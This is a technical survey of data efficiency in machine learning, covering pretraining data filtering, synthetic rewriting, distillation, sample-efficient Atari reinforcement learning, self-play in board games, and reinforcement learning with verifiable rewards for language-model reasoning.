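In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) drew 670 million tokens at random from Common Crawl, applied five filters, and trained models on the unfiltered text and each filtered version for as long as training was useful. For models with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered text seemed unlikely ever to give a lower loss than most of the filtered versions. For models with 330 million parameters or more, it eventually gave the lowest loss. Even pages with their words in random order helped large models, presumably because a page that contains "France" and "Paris" still connects the two.

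The strictest filter left only 2.1% of the sample, or about 14 million tokens, so the unfiltered text had a large advantage in quantity. The computation needed to benefit from unfiltered text also rises steeply with the size of the collection. A billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text outperformed one trained on text filtered like RefinedWeb after about one pass over 670 million tokens, but needed about ten passes when the collection had 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues project that for the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, unfiltered text would overtake filtered text near 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times the computation of the largest pretraining run they cite. They still expect filtering to matter when computation is limited.

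### Rewritten text

A developer can have a language model rewrite a poor page instead of discarding it. Microsoft's Phi models made training on model-written text prominent in 2023. The first, described in *Textbooks Are All You Need* by Gunasekar and colleagues, was trained to write code on about 7 billion tokens. Most were web code filtered for educational value, and the rest were textbooks and exercises generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

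Recent work more often generates new text from existing web pages, to keep it tied to real documents. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) started with 200 million tokens of web text and a 300-million-parameter model whose training already used repetition and strong regularisation. Adding up to 32 rewritten versions of each document steadily lowered the model's loss, by 0.14 in total, which gave a data-efficiency factor of 1.48. This factor is small compared with those for filtering, but the baseline was much stronger.

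The form of rewritten text seems to matter more than the size of the model that writes it. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) varied the instructions, the source pages and the rewriting model. Structured teaching formats worked better than plain paraphrase, and making the rewriting model larger than a billion parameters helped little for most instructions. The paper also repeated the training with different random starting points and data orders for models of four sizes. Rewritten text raised the benchmark score by 4.7 to 5.2 points, while chance differences between runs were at most about half a point.

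*BeyondWeb* (2025), from the developers of a data-curation platform, likewise found that a better rewriting model does not reliably produce better training data. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on BeyondWeb's rewritten text outperformed an 8-billion-parameter model trained on Cosmopedia, an earlier synthetic collection. According to *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on BeyondWeb needed 23.2 billion tokens to match the result a baseline reached with 180 billion, about 7.8 times as many. The developers have a commercial interest in these results, and the comparison does not count the original pages or the computation used to rewrite them.

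That computation can be large. If better data reduce the training computation by a factor of m, a developer can spend up to

1 − 1/m

of the original budget on preparing the data before the saving disappears. For BETR's highest multiplier, 10.4, this share is 90%, but for its lowest, 1.8, it is 44%. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* uses multipliers of six to nine to recommend spending about 80%, though these come from different tests and baselines. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) measured the actual share for its own method. Training the rewriting model and generating the text took 27% of the total computation for a 400-million-parameter model and 19% for one with 1.1 billion. The larger model kept its advantage over one trained on repeated text after both had received further training on instructions. A developer can also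 spread the cost by using the same data for several models.

### Distillation and hidden inputs

In distillation, a language model can learn from text that its teacher has written or from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. With probabilities, the student minimises

−Σ q(v) × log p(v)

where the sum covers every token v in the vocabulary, q is the teacher's probability and p is the student's. Suppose a sentence begins "She ordered a cup of" and continues with "tea". Ordinary training rewards only "tea", while a teacher might give it a probability of 0.5 and "coffee" 0.4. The student learns from one sentence that both are likely, which it would otherwise have to learn from many sentences. The teacher has already extracted this information from its own training data.

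The true amount of data behind a student therefore depends on the teacher, and the same is true of filters and rewriting models.

| Result | What the new model reads | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT with distillation | ImageNet | No extra images, because the teacher used the same ones |
| Kim and colleagues' distilled student | 200 million real tokens and generated text | No extra text, because the teachers used the same tokens |
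| FineWeb-Edu's 33.6% on MMLU | 38 billion tokens | About 440 billion tokens to select from, and the over 15 trillion on which Llama 3 was trained |
| Rewriting of 200 million tokens | The original and up to 32 new versions | The training text of the model that rewrote it |

Some pipelines have several layers of such inputs. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a filter whose examples of good text include pages that a language model rated highly and textbook-style passages that a language model wrote. Under BabyLM's general rule for outside tools, the training text of all these models would count towards the total.

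A developer who already has a good teacher model needs less data, but it would be wrong to conclude that 38 billion tokens are enough to produce the same ability without one. DeiT and Kim and colleagues' student model are better evidence that a method can use less data.

### Training on model output

A model that trains only on another model's output can lose rare information. Suppose a fact appears in one document out of 10,000, and a model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly. If it writes 10,000 documents, the chance that none of them contains the fact is

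(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

A successor trained only on those documents could not recover the fact. Over many generations, such losses accumulate, and errors can too. Researchers call this model collapse.

Keeping the original text reduces the risk, because each new model can still learn what the generated text left out. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, every mixture with 10% to 90% rewritten text did better than the baseline, and the best contained 60% to 80%. The original web text remained necessary for common-sense reasoning and varied language. These experiments cover one round of rewriting, so they do not show what happens when later models train on web pages that earlier models wrote.

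### Quantity and quality

Models trained on filtered or rewritten text have reached the same benchmark scores with several times fewer training tokens, which is evidence against the claim that better results require ever more examples. The same experiments support the claim that data drive progress in another sense, that changes in the training data cause much of the improvement in models. In the FineWeb comparison, only the text changed, while the architecture, training method and number of tokens stayed the same.

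Better selection is also a technical advance. The pages in FineWeb-Edu were already on the web, and the gain came from a method for finding them. That method still needs a large collection to choose from. If applied to only 38 billion tokens of FineWeb, the same filter would have left about 3 billion.

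## Reinforcement learning with fewer interactions

Developers can help reinforcement learning agents learn more from each environment step. On Atari 2600 video games, they have cut the experience an agent needs by a factor of several hundred.

### The Atari 100k benchmark

DQN, the deep Q-network that Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, learned to play Atari games from the screen image and the score. Its usual reference result comes after 200 million frames of each game, or about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second.

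In 2020 Kaiser and colleagues proposed a much smaller budget, now called Atari 100k. An agent learns each of 26 games separately and may take 100,000 environment steps in each. The game repeats every chosen action for four frames, so the budget is 400,000 frames, or 1.85 hours of play (Burchi and Timofte, 2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*).

Points mean different things in different games, so researchers convert them to a human-normalised score:

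score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

On the normalized scale, random play scores 0 and the reference human player scores 1. In Breakout, for example, random play earns 0.9 points and the human earns 30. The agent in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) earned 186.6 points, so its normalized score is (186.6 − 0.9) / (30 − 0.9), or about 6.4.

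Researchers then summarise the 26 scores by their mean or median. Many also report the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of all runs and averages the rest.

### Reusing stored experience

DQN learns a function Q(s, a), its estimate of the total future reward if it takes action a in situation s and plays well afterwards. Later rewards count for slightly less than immediate ones. After each action the agent can check its estimate against

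target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward it received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum covers all the actions a′ available there. The discount γ is a little below 1. If the action earned 1 point, γ is 0.99 and the best next action has an estimated value of 5, the target is 5.95. Training moves Q(s, a) towards that number.

DQN saves every step in a replay buffer and trains on random batches from it, so it can reuse each step, whereas an agent that learned only from its latest step would use each one once. DQN can learn something new each time it revisits a step, because the target depends on its current estimates. If a reward arrives ten steps after the decision that earned it, the first update raises the value of only the tenth step, and later passes through the buffer spread the increase back towards the decision.

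Many newer agents also add up the actual rewards from several steps before relying on an estimate of later rewards. This spreads information about rewards to earlier steps faster and reduces the bias from wrong estimates, but it makes the training targets vary more.

### More updates per step

The replay ratio is the number of gradient updates per environment step. DQN's is 0.25, or one update for every four steps. With batches of 32, it trains on each stored step about eight times on average. BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), which Schwarzer and colleagues introduced in 2023, works best at a replay ratio of 8, so with the same batch size it trains on each step about 256 times.

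Raising the replay ratio, so that an agent trains on the same experience more times, is like training a language model for many epochs and has similar risks. The network can fit its earliest experience so closely that it adapts poorly to later experience. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, trained agents at replay ratios of 1, 2 and 4. At higher ratios, a few parameters in each layer grew much larger than the rest, which they take as a sign that the network is losing its ability to change.

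Errors in the estimates can also compound. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and each estimate is independently too high or too low by 1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is 11 in three cases out of four, so it averages 10.5. The agent then uses this inflated value in its next targets.

Chen and colleagues describe a second loop. Consecutive frames look alike, so when a reward raises the value of an action in one frame, it also raises the value of the same action in the next. The maximum then tends to pick that action again, which raises the first value further. If the agent keeps replaying the same rewarded step, the estimate approaches

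r / (1 − γ)

With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the value estimate rises to 100, even if the agent earned the point only once. The agent breaks this feedback loop by ignoring the action that has just earned a reward when it computes the next target. It also trains several networks, using one to choose the action and another to estimate that action's value.

Resets reduce the overfitting. At intervals, the training program gives part of the network new random parameters but keeps the replay buffer, so the network can relearn from the stored experience. This uses more computation but no new experience. BBF resets on a schedule, while Chen and colleagues reset a layer only when its largest parameter becomes too large compared with the others.

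### Larger networks and ensembles

With resets, weight decay and a high replay ratio, BBF could benefit from a much larger network than earlier agents used on so little data. It has about 39 million parameters. Feigenbaum and colleagues tested whether a still larger one would do better, running every agent five times per game at a replay ratio of 2:

| Agent | Parameters | Interquartile mean | GPU time relative to BBF |
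|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 0.84 | 1 |
| BBF with a wider network | 210 million | 0.72 | 14.0 |
| MeanQ-BBF, an ensemble of five | 195 million | 0.96 | 8.1 |

Widening the single network without retuning the resets or weight decay lowered the score, but dividing roughly the same number of parameters among five separate networks raised it. The ensemble averages the five networks' value estimates to choose actions and compute targets. If the errors were independent, averaging would reduce their typical size by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Each network has its own replay buffer and its own batches to keep the errors as independent as possible.

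Kim and colleagues found a similar advantage for ensembles of language models. In reinforcement learning, computation grows faster with ensemble size because each of the five networks uses estimates from all five to compute its targets. This requires 25 evaluations, compared with one for BBF.

### Predicting one's own representations

Rewards give an agent little to learn from, since most steps in many games earn nothing. The frames carry far more information. In SPR (self-predictive representations), Schwarzer and colleagues gave the agent a second task, predicting how its own internal description of the game will change. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) use a version of this method in *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control*, and it works as follows:

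1. An encoder turns the latest frames into a list of numbers, h.
2. Another network predicts the next list from h and the action that the agent took.
3. The network takes its own prediction and the next recorded action as input, and continues in this way for five steps.
4. An older copy of the encoder computes the lists for the frames that actually followed.
5. Training reduces the squared differences between the predicted and actual lists.

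To predict well, the encoder has to represent things that affect the future, such as a ball's position and direction. These representations help the agent estimate value, and every stored step provides a training signal whether or not it produced a reward.

An agent can also predict the next frame itself. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *NASDAQ* by removing an agent's prediction tasks one at a time. Without them, the agent's mean score on Atari 100k was 0.38 and its median was 0.16. Predicting the next frame raised the mean to 0.86 but left the median at 0.16. Predicting the rewards of the next few steps as well raised the mean to 0.93 and the median to 0.34.

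### Practising inside a learned model

A world model uses such predictions to replace the game for part of the training. SimPLe, the method that Kaiser and colleagues published with the benchmark, learned to predict future frames and rewards, and an agent practised in the resulting imitation of the game. The Dreamer series does the same with compressed descriptions of the frames. One round of training has four stages:

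1. The agent plays the real game and stores its steps.
2. The world model learns from the stored sequences to predict the next description, the reward and whether the game ends.
3. Starting from real situations, the agent chooses actions and the world model predicts what follows, typically for 15 steps.
4. The agent learns from these imagined sequences, using a value estimate for everything beyond the last step.

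An agent can practise on far more imagined steps than real ones, and the benchmark does not count the imagined steps. With the settings Burchi and Timofte publish for their world model, EMERALD, the agent imagines 15 steps from each of 16 × 64 stored situations in every training step, or 15,360 in all. It collects 16 real frames in the same time, so it practises on 960 imagined steps for every real one.

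All this practice depends on 100,000 real steps and on the accuracy of the model's predictions. DreamerV3 (2023) compresses each frame so heavily that it can lose small objects. When Burchi and Timofte reconstructed frames of Crafter, a simplified Minecraft-like game, from DreamerV3's compressed versions, some were missing diamonds and arrows. EMERALD keeps a description of each region of the image.

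Two other recent methods focus the model on whatever moves. *DyMoDreamer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares each frame with the previous one and gives the model a second image containing only the parts that changed and their surroundings. This keeps small objects, such as the ball in Pong, from disappearing. *From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to predict which pixels will change significantly. Adding this task to an existing world model, Simulus, produced EASimulus and raised the mean score from 1.61 to 1.82.

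### Planning inside a learned model

A learned model can also help the agent choose its next move. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye et al., 2021) introduced EfficientZero, which builds on MuZero, a system that had learned both Atari and board games. Before each move, EfficientZero simulates several possible sequences of actions, extends the promising ones and compares their estimated results. It then plays a move that did well in this search.

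The search also improves the training data. It usually selects better actions than the network would alone, so training the network to predict those actions gives the next search a better starting point. EfficientZero adds a self-prediction task like SPR's, so its model learns from more than rewards alone.

### Scores since 2015

| Method | Year | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
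| DQN, 200 million frames, 57 games | 2015 | 2.28 | 0.79 | – |
| SimPLe | 2020 | 0.33 | 0.13 | – |
| SPR | 2021 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 1.94 | 1.09 | – |
| BBF, replay ratio 8 | 2023 | 2.25 | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 1.12–1.25 | 0.47–0.58 | 0.49–0.54 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 2.43 | 1.29 | – |
| DyMoDreamer | 2025 | 1.57 | 0.71 | – |
| EASimulus | 2026 | 1.82 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
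| Chen and colleagues | 2026 | 1.80 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| MeanQ-BBF, replay ratio 2 | 2026 | 2.00 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

All the methods listed below DQN used 400,000 frames per game. The SimPLe scores come from Burchi and Timofte, and the BBF scores come from Chen and colleagues. The mean and median for MeanQ-BBF are calculated from its published scores for each game.

The median rose from 0.13 to 1.09 in about two years and has risen much more slowly since. The highest mean and median in the table both date from 2024. Several newer papers report records, but only among narrower groups of methods. Peng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues leave out agents that search before each move, and Chen and colleagues do not compare their agent with either version of EfficientZero.

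MeanQ-BBF might score higher with more computation. BBF itself had an interquartile mean of 0.84 at a replay ratio of 2, compared with the 1.05 reported at a ratio of 8. Feigenbaum and colleagues expect their ensemble to benefit from the higher ratio too, but lacked the resources to test this.

### The factor of 500

Ye and colleagues describe EfficientZero's performance as close to that of DQN at 200 million frames. The data-efficiency factor is then

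200,000,000 / 400,000 = 500

The factor is approximate because the two methods reached only roughly the same result. EfficientZero has a higher median score than DQN but a lower mean, and the DQN averages cover 57 games, including some that Atari 100k leaves out. The factor also counts all 200 million of DQN's frames. If DQN's scores had almost stopped rising before the end of the run, the true factor would be smaller, just as AlexNet's efficiency gap shrinks when one counts only the epochs it needed.

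Much of the saving came before anyone designed an agent for Atari 100k. In 2017 Hessel and colleagues combined six improvements to DQN in an agent named Rainbow, which matched DQN's final median score after 7 million frames instead of 200 million, a reduction by a factor of about 29. Atari 100k allows only 400,000 frames, which is a further reduction by a factor of 17.5 and a total reduction by a factor of 500.

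The total number of updates has also fallen. DQN made 12.5 million updates over 50 million steps, a replay ratio of 0.25. BBF, at a ratio of 8, made 800,000, about a sixteenth as many, though each update trained a much larger network. More computation per step therefore explains only part of the gain, and the agents also learn more from each update.

### A few games raise the mean

A few very high scores can bring an agent's average near 2 even if it does no better than a person in most games. MeanQ-BBF scores 9.2 in Demon Attack, 7.0 in Boxing, 6.4 in Breakout and 5.3 in Krull, which together make up over half of its total. It averages 1.1 over the other 22 games, and beats the reference human in only ten of the 26.

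The median avoids this problem but ignores most of the results. With 26 games, it is the average of the 13th and 14th highest scores, which MeanQ-BBF gets in Freeway and Chopper Command. MeanQ-BBF could score zero in its 12 weakest games and still have the same median. The interquartile mean uses more of the data but also ignores how badly an agent does in its worst games.

In those games the agents have learned very little. In Private Eye, the human scores 69,571 points and MeanQ-BBF scores 60. In Seaquest, the human scores 42,055 and MeanQ-BBF scores 1,524. EASimulus scores 100 in Private Eye and 1,406 in Seaquest. The set of 26 games also excludes games that need advanced exploration or memory, such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must complete a long series of moves before the first reward.

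Reusing experience helps only to a limited extent in such games. An agent that has never entered a room has no stored steps from it to replay, and its world model has no data on what the room contains. Chen and colleagues also tested their agent on Procgen, a set of games with automatically generated levels, and found little advantage in mazes and other games with rare rewards. They attribute this to the games requiring exploration and long-term planning, which their method was not designed to improve.

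### Differences between runs

Two runs of the same agent can get very different scores because the starting parameters and early actions are random. Most papers report about five runs per game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal and colleagues ran several Atari 100k agents 100 times on each game. They found large discrepancies between conclusions drawn from the published averages and those drawn from a fuller statistical analysis. They recommended reporting the interquartile mean, confidence intervals, and graphs of the share of runs above each score.

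MeanQ-BBF shows how large the uncertainty can be. Its mean score is 2.00, against 1.97 for BBF in the same experiment. In Breakout, the standard deviation across its five runs was 107.9 points, which gives a standard error of about 48 points, or 1.7 in normalised score. An error of that size in one game shifts the 26-game mean by 0.06, twice the difference between the two agents. Combining the spreads for all the games gives a standard error of about 0.12 for the difference, so the two means are statistically indistinguishable.

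The interquartile means, 0.96 for MeanQ-BBF and 0.84 for BBF, are better evidence that the ensemble helps, though the improvement is uneven across games. MeanQ-BBF matched or beat BBF in 15 games, but in Kangaroo it scored less than half as much.

Reported scores for the same method also vary between papers. DreamerV3's mean ranges from 1.12 to 1.25 and its median from 0.47 to 0.58, because authors use different versions and reimplementations. A gain of 0.1 over a number copied from an earlier paper is therefore weak evidence of improvement. Running both methods again under the same conditions gives a fairer comparison.

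### Tuning on the same games

The limit of 100,000 steps applies to a finished agent and excludes the experience developers used to design it. A team that compares 50 combinations of settings on all 26 games uses 50 times the limit on each game before the final run. The chosen settings reflect some of what the team learned from those attempts, and someone with a new game and only two hours of experience would not have that help.

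Researchers can reduce this problem by fixing the settings in advance. Feigenbaum and colleagues kept almost all of BBF's published settings and did not tune the number of networks, although Schwarzer and colleagues had developed BBF on the same benchmark. In their work on self-prediction, Liu and colleagues chose the weight of the new task using two simulated robots' running tasks, then used that weight for all 28 tasks in the set. DreamerV3 uses the same settings for more than 150 tasks.

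Atari agents are also trained and tested on the same game layouts, whereas the Procgen benchmark tests agents on levels they haven't seen. Chen and colleagues trained an agent on 200 levels of each game, and it averaged a normalised score of 0.40 on new levels, compared with 0.33 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. However, each agent trained for 25 million steps, 250 times the Atari 100k budget.

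### Computation per step

Learning from two hours of play can take days of computation. Burchi and Timofte timed the training of three world models on Breakout, using one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics processor. EMERALD took 17 hours, Δ-IRIS took 27, and DIAMOND, which generates detailed images of future frames, took 75. DyMoDreamer takes about 5.5 hours per game on the newer RTX 4090.

Further gains in data efficiency can require much more computation. MeanQ-BBF used eight times as much GPU time as BBF to raise the interquartile mean score by 14%. That would often not be worthwhile for Atari, where an emulator can easily generate millions of frames. It makes more sense when every step requires a laboratory, a patient or a physical machine, provided that the agent has time to compute between steps.

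Some researchers instead aim for good results with less computation. The agent in *NASDAQ* has about a fortieth as many parameters as the full DreamerV3. Its mean score on Atari 100k is lower (0.93 against 1.25), but it averaged 606 out of 1,000 on 28 simulated control tasks with camera images, compared with DreamerV3's 463.

### Crafter and Minecraft

Crafter tests longer chains of actions than most Atari games. A player has to gather materials, make tools and survive, and the game records 22 achievements. The score is

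exp[(1/22) × Σ ln(1 + s)] − 1

where s is the percentage of episodes in which the player unlocks an achievement. The logarithm makes it more valuable to learn a rare achievement than to perfect a common one. EMERALD scored 58.1% after 10 million steps, while human experts scored 50.5% and the largest DreamerV3 39.6%.

That budget is 100 times larger than Atari 100k's. EMERALD also remained much weaker than the experts at the hardest tasks, collecting a diamond in 0.5% of episodes compared with their 12%. It made up for this by placing plants, making swords and defeating skeletons more reliably.

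*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned Minecraft without playing the game during training. It learned a world model from recordings of human players and then practised inside that model. When tested in the real game, it obtained diamonds in fewer than 1% of attempts, a task that takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

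Dreamer 4 trained without taking any steps in the environment, learning instead from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. This approach is useful where trial and error would be dangerous and recordings already exist. The result gives little evidence of how fast an agent can learn a game that nobody has recorded.

### A robot that learned to walk in an hour

In *DayDreamer* (2022), Wu, Escontrela and colleagues trained physical robots with an earlier version of Dreamer, without a simulator. A four-legged robot started on its back and learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour. The researchers then began pushing it, and within ten minutes it learned to withstand the pushes or stand back up.

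The robot kept moving while a separate computer updated the world model and trained with it, so the extra computation did not delay data collection. In Tucker and colleagues' terms, this method learns a simple task from real-world robot data alone, because even the world model is learned from the robot's own experience.

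## Learning with few or no human examples

An Atari agent needs no human demonstrations because the game supplies its reward. Board game programs can learn the same way. In 2016 the strongest Go program still began by imitating people, but by the end of 2017 its successors played better and had learned without any human games. Researchers have since trained language models in a similar way, on problems whose answers a program can check.

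### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Older chess programs judged positions with rules that experts had written and tuned. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, nobody found such rules that worked well for Go. Go programs had to learn from records of past games or from self-play, in which a program plays against itself.

DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong players in about 160,000 online games, then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero skipped the human games and started from random play. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). MuZero also had to learn how each move would change the position.

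| System | Human games | Self-play games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016 version | 160,000 | About 31 million | Beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 0 | 4.9 million | Beat the AlphaGo version that had defeated Lee Sedol 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 0 | 29 million | Beat AlphaGo Master, a stronger version, 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 0 | 21 million | Beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |
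| AlphaZero, chess | 0 | 44 million | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 0 | 24 million | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
| MuZero | 0 | – | Matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, and slightly surpassed it in Go |

The AlphaZero figures come from *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), and the rest come from DeepMind's papers on the other systems. Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs. Critics thought the match conditions handicapped Stockfish, but in a later match of 1,000 games AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

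AlphaGo Zero used no human games, and the version trained for three days played about a sixth as many games against itself as AlphaGo had. Each game took far more computation because AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before every move, while AlphaGo's networks had chosen their self-play moves without looking ahead.

DeepMind also trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games. This network predicted human moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training. Imitating people had therefore limited how well a program could play.

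### The self-play loop

AlphaZero's training repeats five steps:

1. A neural network takes a position and returns a probability p for each legal move and an estimate v of the final result.
2. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by the network. This search produces better move probabilities, π.
3. The program chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends.
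4. The rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
5. Training adjusts the network, and the new version plays the next games.

The adjustment reduces

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a) + c × ‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. If the network gives a position a value of 0.2 and the player goes on to win, the error is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term, a sum over all moves a, pushes the network's probabilities towards those of the search. The third keeps the parameters θ small.

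As in EfficientZero, the network learns from the search, and here the final result of each game corrects both. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the player, so the games stay hard enough to learn from.

For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's AI processors to generate games as training data and 64 newer ones to train the network. Each version of AlphaZero learned from 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion positions including any repeats.

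AlphaZero played over four times as many games of Go as the three-day AlphaGo Zero and was only slightly stronger. AlphaGo Zero may have needed fewer games partly because it turned each position into eight by rotating and reflecting the board. AlphaZero did not use this augmentation because chess and shogi lack the same symmetry.

Systems trained with "zero human data" still relied on human knowledge. DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules, a suitable representation of the board and an exact test of who had won. MuZero planned without the rules, but its real games still ran in a program that enforced them and determined the winner. With such a program, a developer can generate as many correctly labelled games as the available computation allows. No comparable program can determine whether an essay is good or a diagnosis is right.

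### KataGo

In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), David Wu describes KataGo, a program that greatly reduced the computation needed for self-play learning. It overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, with about 1.4 years of GPU time instead of 74, a compute multiplier of about 50. KataGo played 4.2 million games and ELF OpenGo 20 million, so the data-efficiency factor in games was only about 5. The rest of the reduction came from using less computation per game, for example by searching deeply for only some of the moves.

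KataGo also learned more from each game. AlphaZero's network learns only whether the player won, while KataGo's also predicts the final score and who will control each of the board's 361 points. This helps it identify which part of the board decided the game. Wu estimates that training would have taken about 1.65 times as much computation without these extra predictions, and about 1.55 times as much without Go-specific information, such as which stones could be captured by a well-known sequence of moves. Part of the efficiency gain therefore depended on human knowledge of Go, though not on human games.

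### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Some tasks for language models have results that a program can check. It can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run tests on computer code. Researchers call training on such tasks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. One widely used algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), and one update works as follows:

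1. The model writes several responses to the same problem. Each response is one rollout.
2. A program gives each response a reward r, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for any other.
3. The algorithm computes each response's advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards.
4. Training makes the tokens in responses with a positive advantage more likely and those in responses with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on how much any probability can usefully change in one update keeps training stable.

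If two of eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct response then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

The method therefore needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts has only a 0.8% chance of including a correct one. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that this is why developers still need large numbers of expert demonstrations. These give the model some chance of success, which reinforcement learning can then increase.

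### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that a strong pretrained model could improve at mathematics without fine-tuning on worked solutions. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from its V3 base model using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, with rewards for correct answers and for following a required response format. According to the 2025 *Nature* version of the paper, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

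R1-Zero's reinforcement learning ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 responses per problem, for a total of about 5.3 million responses. The base model had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the reinforcement learning still needed problems with known answers. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. DeepSeek trained the final model, R1, on thousands of examples of readable reasoning before reinforcement learning and on a much larger set of examples later.

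### A thousand worked solutions

Two other 2025 projects still used worked solutions, but very few of them. LIMO ("Less Is More for Reasoning") trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba to imitate 817 solutions, and its AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. For s1, Muennighoff and colleagues chose 1,000 problems from a collection of 59,000 by difficulty, variety and quality. A model trained on these scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 36.7% for one trained on 1,000 randomly chosen problems. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, which is one more correct answer out of 30 than training on the selected 1,000.

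However, much larger reasoning models had written the solutions. Those in s1 came from Google's Gemini, and LIMO drew on models such as DeepSeek-R1. Both are distillation, so the count of about a thousand examples leaves out the training of the teacher models.

### Problems that the model invents

Absolute Zero, by Andrew Zhao and colleagues (2025), also removed the human-written problems. One language model both proposes and solves short programming puzzles, which can involve predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, or writing a program that fits some examples. A Python interpreter runs the code and checks the answers, much as the rules of Go determine who has won.

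To keep the puzzles at a useful level of difficulty, the training program gives the proposer no reward for a puzzle that the solver always or never solves. For other puzzles, the reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, so a puzzle solved in a quarter of attempts earns 0.75. The training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Unlike AlphaZero, the model did not start from random parameters and had already learned to program from human code.

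### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, on a single problem. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average on six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave almost the same results, 73.6% and 35.9%.

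The training problem did not have to be difficult, or even be paired with the right answer. One that worked nearly as well concerns the pressure of wind on a sail, which varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind speed. The last step is taking the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.70, but the dataset lists the answer as 12.8. In 128 attempts before training, the model answered 12.7 or 12.70 about 58% of the time and 12.8 about 6% of the time.

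The number of rollouts did not shrink with the number of problems. The training program filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem, and the model wrote eight responses to each copy, so one step used 1,024 rollouts. The best result came after 2,000 steps:

1,024 × 2,000 = 2,048,000 rollouts

Each response in the single-problem run could be up to 3,072 tokens long, so the model generated at most 6.3 billion tokens. The run on 1,209 problems reached its best average after 1,560 steps, or about 1.6 million rollouts. The single-problem run therefore has a data-efficiency factor of 1,209 when measured in human-written problems, but 0.78 when measured in rollouts, because it needed more of them.

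To find the problem, Wang and colleagues first had to train on the full dataset of 1,209 problems for 500 steps and rank them by how much the model's success rate on each had varied. The ranking mattered little, since 12 of the 14 individual problems they list raised the MATH500 score by at least 28 points. The published scores are probably slightly high for both dataset sizes, because the team saved a version of the model every 20 steps and chose the one that did best on the six tests.

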